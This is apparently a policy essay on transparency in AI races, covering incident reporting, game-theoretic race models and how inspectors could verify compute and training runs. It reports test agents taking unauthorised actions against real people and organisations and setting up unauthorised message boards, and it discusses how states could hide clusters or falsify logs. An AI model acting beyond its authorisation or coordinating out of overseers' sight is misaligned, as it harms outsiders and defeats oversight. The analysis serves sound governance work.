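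Accident investigation also works across borders. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes investigates, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may take part. The stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The Soviet Union joined the organisation behind these rules in 1970, during the Cold War. Researchers at MIT estimate that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, navigation and training explain much of the fall, and nobody knows how much shared reports contributed.

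Reports help only if somebody acts on them. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the US regulator estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The regulator let the aircraft keep flying, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

Nuclear power has a similar history. Tests at a plant in Lithuania in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power of a Soviet-designed reactor instead of reducing it. The designers knew about the fault but had not corrected it by April 1986, when it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl. Soviet authorities announced the accident only after a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires states to quickly notify others of accidents that could spread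 significant radiation across borders.

In 1989 plant operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members send teams to review each other's plants. They keep the reports confidential, which makes it easier to be candid but prevents the public from judging the results. Membership did not prevent the 2011 accident at the Fukushima plant in Japan. The plant's owner calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres but built no defences against one that high, and a wave of about that height led to meltdowns in three reactors.

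AI has the beginnings of a similar system. On 28 July 2026 the AI Security Institute discovered that agents it was testing had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. The Institute contained the problem within about an hour and published its *Incident Report* a week later. METR cites the report when noting that other companies' agents had also set up unauthorised message boards.

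Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents had used such boards in training since May. If the company noticed at the time, a duty to report near misses could have given other testers about two months' warning.

AI incidents are easier to hide than plane crashes or radioactive fallout, because they can happen entirely inside a company's data centre. Reporting them can also reveal commercial secrets. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI withheld some figures and allowed METR to publish only thirty direct extracts from its agents' reasoning. Armed forces would probably ask for wider exceptions. The 1986 nuclear convention lets states decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, and a convention on AI incidents could easily end up with a similar gap.

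### Matching a rival's precautions

A developer is more willing to delay a release for testing if it expects its rival to do the same, so testing poses the same trust dilemma as the wider race. *The Closing Window* concludes that almost any kind of lasting restraint depends on each state being able to check what its rivals are doing.

Disclosure could also reduce safety. A side with proof that its rival is cutting corners on safety has a reason to do the same, and in formal models, more information can increase risk-taking when a race is close.

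There is little evidence on which effect would be stronger. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, all large developers, and they finished in the middle of the table. It suggests that such companies want to avoid especially low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If that is right, public comparison may discourage the worst behaviour without producing a competition to be the most careful. Governments in a military rivalry would care less about their reputations and more about whether the other side was gaining on them.

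A rival also has to believe that the precautions are real. Several Western developers have published safety frameworks that set out how they will look for severe risks and respond to any they find. Bucknall and colleagues note that leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary safety commitments issued by a state-linked research institute. Each side can read the other's promises, but the documents do not show whether testers had enough time or whether managers listened to them.

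### What if nobody can measure the risk?

The main objection to disclosure as a safety measure is that developers cannot disclose measurements they do not know how to make. An aircraft maker can show that a wing is strong enough by loading it to one and a half times the greatest force expected in service, but nobody has an equivalent test for the behaviour of an advanced AI system.

The AI Security Institute (2026) raised this problem in a letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026. It wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Institute also believed, though it stressed its uncertainty, that AI capabilities could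 advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Two governments could therefore exchange all their test results and still not know whether either country's systems were safe. Good scores might even encourage them to rely on systems that would fail under untested conditions.

The Hugging Face investigation had the same limit despite unusually good access. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but METR says they could not rule them out. They also did not investigate whether the attacking agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is what a government would most need to know about a rival's system.

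Disclosure can also come too late. According to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and risks were now emerging during development. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so a system card published when a product goes on sale would not have warned anyone.

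Supporters can reply that rivals benefit from knowing that a risk is unmeasured. Suppose an exchange of test records showed that the 10% chance of losing control in the earlier American example was a guess based on very little evidence, and American officials raised it to 30%. That is higher than the 20% chance that China would build, so they would now do better to hold back. Chinese officials who read the same records might reach the same conclusion about their own project. If both governments kept their doubts private, each could go on assuming that the other had solved the problem.

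This reply depends on officials becoming more cautious when they learn how little anyone knows. Some will treat the lack of proof of danger as a reason to continue, especially if their own developers are confident. A government may also suspect that a rival's warnings are meant to slow it down. Test records that expose faults in the rival's own systems would be more convincing than general statements of concern, since the rival has something to lose by publishing them.

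### What rivals can share safely

Rivals can help each other make their AI systems safer without sharing everything about them. Bucknall and colleagues examined what could go wrong in four possible areas of cooperation. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help one country catch up with another, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to plant a hidden flaw.

They concluded that research on verification and the writing of shared protocols are the easier areas. A method for confirming how much compute a training run used, for example, would probably not make models more capable. But a partner could build in a secret weakness and later use it to fake compliance. Developing the method in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that risk. Protocols reveal little because they mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form. Countries could agree on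 what counts as an AI incident, what a report should contain and who should receive it, which would allow them to compare accidents without describing how their models work. They could also set standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own security arrangements secret.

Sharing infrastructure and testing models jointly are harder to do safely. Computing power provided for safety experiments could be used to train dangerous models instead, and software for safety research may speed up other research too. Tests of whether a model could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons involve knowledge that governments keep secret for good reason. Some testing tools carry less risk. Britain and Singapore, for example, have each developed general testing software, which a network of national AI safety institutes used in a joint exercise.

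Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more often than researchers from any other pair of countries, and since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner for Americans writing about AI safety. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors.

The study ranks areas by how risky they are to share but does not estimate how much sharing each would improve safety. Some of the most valuable techniques may be the hardest to share. For example, a developer that taught a rival to train models on human feedback would also help the rival compete.

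Cold War governments faced a simpler version of this problem. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American warheads worked. An AI safety technique would likewise be a good candidate for sharing if it reduced risks that rival countries both want to avoid and could be explained without revealing the details of how a company trains its best model.

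## Can knowing more about a rival make a race more dangerous?

It can, because two states that learn they are nearly level have more reason to skip safety tests than when each was guessing. Saving a little time could now decide the race. This is the most serious theoretical objection to transparency, since it applies even if every disclosure is truthful. It rests on a few mathematical models, in which openness is more dangerous than secrecy mainly when a slight lead almost guarantees victory. The models also assume that states reveal only how capable they are and have no agreement to restrain themselves, so they are a better argument against publishing capabilities than against checking compliance with an agreement.

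### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented the original model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins and switches on its AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

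A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range up to a maximum μ, which determines how much skill counts. Cutting corners can add at most 1 to a team's score, so it matters little when μ is 10 but can overturn any lead in capability when μ is 0.5.

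Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. The formulas below are for two teams.

Suppose neither team knows any capability, even its own. Both choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *es*, the amount by which the team values its own success over its rival's. But the team runs an extra risk of ε in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain, ε*es*/μ, equals the loss, ε/2, when *s* = μ/(2*e*). If μ/(2*e*) is 1 or more, both teams take full precautions.

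If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the same trade-off gives *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), again capped at 1. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win, while a weak team takes more risk.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap between them, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the team behind must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so winning is worth just under *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The team behind therefore has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader chooses exactly that level, or 1 if the gap is at least *e*, so the winner takes almost no precautions when the teams are almost level.

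The table gives the probability of disaster in two cases, averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have.

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, μ = 3 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 15% | 82% |
| Both capabilities | 30% | 73% |

In the first case, publishing capabilities doubles the danger overall, although it makes some races safer. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 2.6 and 2.5. If each knows only its own, both take full precautions. If they know both, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 90%. With teams at 1.5 and 0.3, the effect is reversed. A leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster, but one that knows both takes full precautions. The overall danger still rises because near ties are common and dangerous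 enough to outweigh these gains.

In the second case, skill counts for so little that no team is careful under private information. Even a team with the highest possible capability, 0.4, chooses a safety level of only 0.27. Public information helps here because some leaders can see that they have room to be more cautious, but the chance of disaster is still 73%. If enmity stays at 0.5, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once μ rises above about 1.67.

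The risk is lowest in both cases when teams know least, but keeping them ignorant is hardly a practical policy. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this state of ignorance, because they knew their resources but not which approaches would work. Developers who publish scores on the same tests know far more. In the first case, extra teams add more risk than extra information does. With five teams instead of two, the risks become 40%, 50% and 54%.

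### How luck changes the result

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption to make about research. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of the set-up, with two states, and added luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

Here *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning. A side with a lead of 0.25 in *k* wins 56% of the time at *m* = 1, 82% at *m* = 6 and 99% at *m* = 20.

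In a case plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above 6. At lower values public information is safer, until *m* is so low and luck matters so much that nobody takes risks.

States that learn about each other may compete less if they find they are far apart, but take more risks with safety if they find they are close. Luck weakens the incentive for close rivals to take these risks. Between evenly matched states, a small gain in performance raises the chance of winning by *m*/4 times that gain, where *m* measures how much performance, rather than luck, decides the winner. Halving *m* therefore halves the incentive to skip a test. When states have private information, risk falls more slowly as luck increases, because much of it comes from weak competitors, whose chances barely change with a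 little more luck.

As *m* grows without limit, the model reduces to the earlier one, whose formulas give a disaster risk of about 49% in the plotted case whether information is private or public. At these values, then, openness does noticeable harm only in races that are highly but not perfectly decisive. A larger μ would increase the harm.

The basic version also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. But a lagging AI developer's tests could surely cause one too, which makes the race more dangerous no matter what the states know.

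Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is high when researchers are confident about what remains to be done, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and American work was secret. By 1944 the Manhattan Project was using 0.4% of US economic output. But the United States had also entered the war, which would explain much of the change.

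For AI, the claim that automated research could turn a lead of months into a permanent one implies that *m* is very high. A government that believes this has the most reason both to want to see its rival's progress and to fear what each side will do once it sees the other's. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recommended openness for early, uncertain stages of research, and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. That advice is harder to apply to frontier AI in 2026. In their plain-language summary, they also caution readers against relying too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

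### Sputnik and other historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four cases, one for each combination of information and gap.

| Case | Information | Gap between rivals | Risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet missile race, 1950s | Private | Large | High |
| South African nuclear weapons | Private | Small | Low |
| Space race | Public | Small | High |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |

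In the missile race, the United States armed heavily because it wrongly believed that it was far behind, on the other side of a "missile gap". With Sputnik, however, accurate news started a race. Each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, but Washington underestimated Soviet progress, and President Dwight Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. The American project, Vanguard, fell behind schedule. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik 1 into orbit, and amateur radio operators around the world could hear its signal.

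After Sputnik, the Americans knew they were behind, but not by much. Officials told Eisenhower in October 1957 that an Army rocket could have launched a satellite at least a year earlier. The government hurried the Vanguard program along, and its rocket exploded on the launch pad in December in the first attempt to orbit a satellite. The Army's rocket succeeded on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. By the mid-1960s NASA was receiving more than 4% of the federal budget.

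Sputnik is good evidence that a public demonstration can speed up a close rival, but weaker evidence about safety. The rocket that exploded had no crew, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races. Their example of its dangers is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended. The fire that killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967 and the crash that killed the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov three months later are better examples of haste, but they came almost ten years after Sputnik. The rocket that carried Sputnik was also a long-range missile, so Americans were reacting to a military threat as well as to a lost race.

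The other two cases are more doubtful. South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, and no rival raced against it. But it was far less capable than the superpowers that opposed its programme, and the secret leaked. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, and other countries responded with diplomacy rather than a race, pressing South Africa until it abandoned the site.

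Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil held back because they could see that the nuclear powers were too far ahead. But both countries had run secret enrichment programmes, and the return of civilian government probably did more to end them than the nuclear powers' lead did.

These cases illustrate the model's logic but cannot test it. The model's creators chose them, each combination has only one example, and nobody measured the capability gap or the precautions taken. A proper test would start from a full list of technology races and measure the capability gap and precautions in each before looking at the outcomes.

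In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants, who chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move also had a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Neither of their two main preregistered predictions held. Participants played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

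In a later, exploratory analysis, the odds that a participant chose the unsafe move were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Since all participants could see their opponent's moves, the experiment cannot show whether secrecy would have been safer. But it somewhat supports the idea that rivals copy each other's care as well as recklessness. A model in which rivals see only each other's capability cannot represent this copying.

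### When the state behind gambles

A near tie is not always the most dangerous position. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states can wait instead of making a single choice. In each period, a state may learn more about the technology, and it decides whether to deploy what it has or wait until it can deploy more safely. Both states always know how advanced the other is.

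If two rival states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, the trailing state waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But if the two are very hostile and the trailing state has a real chance, it deploys technology it does not yet understand. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the trailing state can get the same performance at less risk. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a foot race. Runners who are level may not dare to cheat, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly too far back can win only by cutting the course.

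Showing two states that they are close is therefore harmful in some models but not in others. In Armstrong and colleagues' model a tie removes almost all caution, while in this one it can restore some. Much of the difference comes from the option to wait, which real governments have. Stafford and colleagues also consider a world in which great powers can keep no secrets from each other. Hostile rivals at the same level might take fewer risks, but stolen knowledge would make some hopeless competitors capable, and a state with a temporary lead would be tempted to use it while it lasted.

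In the same model, sharing safety techniques can also increase the danger. In one example with fairly low enmity, deploying the most powerful available version carries a 21% chance of disaster, and both states refrain from using it until they have mastered the technology. If engineers reduce that chance to 16%, both states use it at every stage, and the overall danger rises. Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists should sometimes wait to share safety research until it makes a large difference. Where enmity is high and states would deploy anyway, even a small improvement helps.

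### Attacking before a known finishing date

A frightened rival can also use disclosed information to decide when to attack. In Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), a state that is watching its rival develop nuclear weapons delays war for as long as it can, then attacks when the rival seems about to acquire one.

Bas and Coe divide a nuclear weapons programme into two stages. A state watching the programme attacks if it receives a signal that the programme has reached the second stage. A signal that the programme is still in the first stage resets the watcher's suspicion to zero and delays any attack. If the watcher receives no signal for long enough, it may also attack, because the programme could have advanced unseen. This can lead to a "mistaken" war against a state that was nowhere near a bomb.

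Some evidence suggests that timing matters. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, in Chicago Policy Review, describes 219 historical cases. Preventive attacks followed in about 6% of cases where a nuclear programme seemed less than four years from success, and in 1.9% of cases where it seemed further away. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near. The comparison of actual attacks rests on very few events, since even 6% of all 219 cases would be only 13.

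The end of the American nuclear monopoly shows how a wrong estimate can help keep the peace. In June 1946 President Harry Truman wrote a private note about building up atomic bombs that included the words "drop one on Stalin", but the United States did nothing to stop the Soviet programme. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) argues that the United States held back partly because it expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA put the most probable date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested its first one the next month. An accurate forecast could have strengthened the case for attack, although historians also attribute American restraint to unreadiness for war and moral objections.

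The 2003 invasion of Iraq suggests that knowing too little about a rival can also be dangerous. An essay on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, argues that uncertainty made that war possible. Inspections had produced ambiguous results, and Western governments could not conclude that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended. The United States attacked Iraq, which turned out to have no such weapons, but not North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme. Openness would have protected Iraq because the truth was reassuring, but it would not protect a state that really was months from a weapon its rival could not tolerate.

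If a state gave advance notice of a large AI training run, as in Daley's proposed agreement, a rival could use the start date and the compute required to estimate when the run would end. If the rival expected the model to bring a decisive advantage, it would also have a deadline for sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the threat of sabotage as stabilising, and the threat does keep the peace if it persuades the state not to start the project. If the project goes ahead anyway, better information mainly helps the rival choose when to attack.

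In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists both hiding AI facilities and offering transparency among the ways to avert a preventive attack. A state cannot fully do both. Hiding a project makes an attack less likely to succeed, while opening it may make an attack seem unnecessary, but only if the rival can tolerate what it finds.

### Safety warnings can reveal progress too

A state that reports dangers but keeps quiet about its capabilities may still run into these problems. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. The warning helps outsiders defend themselves. But advanced projects produce such findings more often, so the warning is also evidence to a competitor that the laboratory is ahead. The competitor may then speed up, even though it believes the warning.

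Advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they report less often. Paying laboratories to report draws out more warnings, but it also makes each warning more likely to speed up the rival. Over a wide range of values, doubling a laboratory's benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so the number of accelerations quadruples.

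If reporting were compulsory, advanced laboratories could no longer stay silent. Ding considers compulsory publication only as a benchmark, but finds that in cases where a rival would sometimes speed up after a voluntary warning, it would always speed up after a compulsory one, because compulsory warnings are more likely to come from advanced laboratories. However, defenders would hear about every danger instead of only some. Ding also finds that adding a confidential channel for warning a smaller audience can sharply reduce the chance that a given public warning provokes a rival.

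Two events in 2026 resemble the model. In April, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own cybersecurity access programme, but public records do not show whether the announcement changed its plans. The link is clearer in the second event, where OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, even though rumours are a much weaker signal than a verified report.

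### What this means for disclosure

None of the models of capability disclosure includes the arrangement that supporters of enforced transparency want. States in these models learn how strong a rival is but not how careful it is, and the models include no agreements, inspections or penalties for cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues note that better coordination could let teams agree on more safety than they would choose alone, and that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach.

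When rivals can agree to slow down, knowing more about each other can make a race less dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that have a way to slow down together but can see each other's internal capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. In a trust dilemma, fast and reliable information makes restraint possible. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) goes further, modeling a pact in which the leading state shares some discoveries and the state behind gives up one kind of technology.

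The order of steps therefore matters. Two close and hostile rivals that exchanged capability reports before agreeing on any limits would take the risk that Armstrong and colleagues describe. If they agreed on limits first and then exchanged evidence of compliance, that evidence would give each a reason to hold back. It could often be a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a state had carried out any undeclared training run above the threshold. Such answers would reveal less than test scores about who was ahead, though a declared run still gives some idea of the model it will produce.

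Warnings about specific dangers could go first to the people who can act on them, through a confidential channel, with public notice later. Confidentiality is not enough for declarations of training runs, because rivals are meant to read them. A required pause between the end of training and the first use of a model would help. The developer would then not gain an advantage as soon as training ended, and a worried rival would have time to ask questions before deciding whether to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes the related point that reassurance need not last forever, because the strategic situation may change before it runs out.

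States could not solve this problem by releasing only reassuring information. If a joint secretariat told two rivals whenever they were far apart and said nothing when they were close, both would soon work out that silence meant they were close. To avoid this, the secretariat would have to report the same items on the same schedule, whatever they showed.

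## What would states declare, and how would inspectors check it?

Under an agreement like the one Daley describes, each state would list its AI chips and data centres, announce large training runs in advance, and regularly report how the chips had been used. Inspectors would compare these declarations with other evidence, such as chip makers' sales records, power readings and interviews with staff. If a state used declared chips for a very large secret run, inspectors would have a good chance of noticing, though some of the equipment they would want does not exist yet. Undeclared chips are a harder problem, which grows as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

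By 2025 the European Union, the United States and China had all introduced some form of self-reporting for AI developers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Baker and colleagues divide that oversight into four questions: whether the declared computing happened as the operator described, whether it followed the rules, whether the known chips did anything else, and whether the state has other chips that it did not declare.

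Daley's agreement sets no limit on what a state may train, so the question about rules matters least. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of the other questions inspectors were worst at answering. If inspectors would catch 95% of false reports from known data centres but only 30% of hidden data centres, a careful cheat would hide a data centre, and inspectors would have about a 30% chance of catching it.

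### Listing the chips

States would first submit a baseline declaration listing every chip the agreement covers, its location and its owner. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, models such a list on the inventories of nuclear material that states send to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Data-centre operators would confidentially report their chips, along with their servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Inspectors could check the chip count against the other equipment. For example, an operator that lists 20,000 chips but has enough cooling for 50,000 would need to explain the difference. Krawec doubts that this could happen soon, since no international body has the power to demand such reports.

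Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could check the list against those companies' production records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU* (a GPU is the most common kind of AI chip), point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the processors' finest features. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre, then inspect random samples to confirm that the chips were still there. China also makes its own AI chips, so American inspectors would need records from Chinese factories too.

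Older chips are harder to account for because nobody tracked them this way when they were sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public data links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably identify the owners of many of the others, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and a public catalogue of the largest data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

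Small gaps in the list could matter a lot. If a state had 3 million chips and inspectors could confirm 90% of them, the remaining 300,000 would be enough for a very large secret training run.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly train one model across several sites. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips in person and installing cameras to show that none left the building. A later system could measure how quickly a chip replied to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

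### How big is a hidden training run?

Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 290,000 H100s to finish in that time. If each chip, with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, used 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster would draw about 400 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten round to 1 kilowatt per chip, which would give 290 megawatts.

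Newer chips make the cluster smaller. The fastest versions of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. About 116,000 of them could complete the same run in 100 days. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, they would draw about 230 megawatts.

The table shows how quickly the task of finding a cluster changes with the size of the run.

| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Approximate power |
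|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. A data centre of that size can fit in a fairly small building but needs rows of cooling towers usually seen on much larger buildings. One a tenth of the size has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or supermarket's. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure is based on one public study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

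Electricity records are useful in a similar range. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, which distinguishes it from most offices and shops but not from a cryptocurrency mine. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate individually, but between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would also need local power companies to cooperate.

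Concealment weakens both methods. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could completely rule out a hidden cluster of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take nearly eight years on 10,000 chips and about 290 days on 100,000. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, however, 10,000 hidden chips could reach it in 29 days. Inspection is therefore realistic if the agreement covers only the very largest runs, and much harder if it covers smaller ones.

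### Announcing runs and reporting on them

Before a large run, the developer would tell its government, which would notify the secretariat. The notice might give the location, start date, number of chips and planned amount of computation. The secretariat could then compare these details with later evidence. For example, if a developer announced a 100-day run and the chips were still at full power on day 150, inspectors would ask why.

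Operators would then send routine records of all the work their chips had done. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence policy, notes that an agreement could compel data centres to produce such logs once monitors had identified the sites. The secretariat would add up the reported work and look for chip-hours that were unaccounted for. Three million H100s provide 7.2 billion chip-hours in 100 days, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP uses about 700 million of them, or nearly 10%. To rule out a hidden run of that size, inspectors would have to account for well over 90% of the chip-hours.

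An operator could falsify the logs, so inspectors need a way to test them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which operators commit to their records in advance, which they could do by sending a short digital fingerprint of each record soon after the work is done. If an operator later changed a record, the fingerprint would no longer match. Inspectors would then choose records at random and test them, for instance by repeating a small part of the computation on a computer they trust. If 10% of the records were false, testing 44 of them would give a 99% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the test can recognise a false record, and researchers are still working on tests that a determined state could not fool.

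Monitoring devices would give inspectors evidence that does not depend on the operator's own reports. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between servers or chips, and inspectors can compare that sample with the work the operator reported. Taps could go into existing data centres, but those that captured everything passing between chips would require new versions of the surrounding hardware. Other sensors could measure power use. A full electrical load would cast doubt on a report that the chips were idle, though power readings give only a rough estimate of how much computing took place.

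Data centres could also make large training runs harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer customers' questions, but they could not efficiently join thousands of others to train a large model.

The most precise evidence would come from security features inside the chips. Each chip could sign a certificate recording which program it had run and on what data. The security features in current chips probably could not withstand a government trying to defeat them. Baker and colleagues note that in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities across its own security technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Engineers often cannot repair a flaw in a chip after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

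### Visiting sites and talking to staff

On a routine visit, inspectors could count chips, match their serial numbers to the baseline list, and check that nobody had interfered with cameras or sensors. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that without special tools, a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a simpler solution, whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read but not change experiment logs, code and internal messages, and could question employees. Companies already keep most of these records for their own use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes a domestic precedent in the American nuclear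 industry, whose regulator has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. But whole-lab inspection would show a rival far more than the narrow selection of records in Daley's plan, and its supporters accept that trade secrets would leak.

Employees can reveal things that machines do not record. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people knew about a secret run and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. If the state used only 20 carefully chosen people, each with a 0.1% chance of reporting it, that chance would fall to 2%. Whistleblower programmes are therefore much better at exposing a breach by an ordinary company than one by a small, loyal military team.

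Protection and rewards could make people more willing to speak. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and points to an American financial regulator that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Interviews can also catch people who had not planned to reveal anything, because their accounts may conflict. Scher would support research into better lie detectors, while Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

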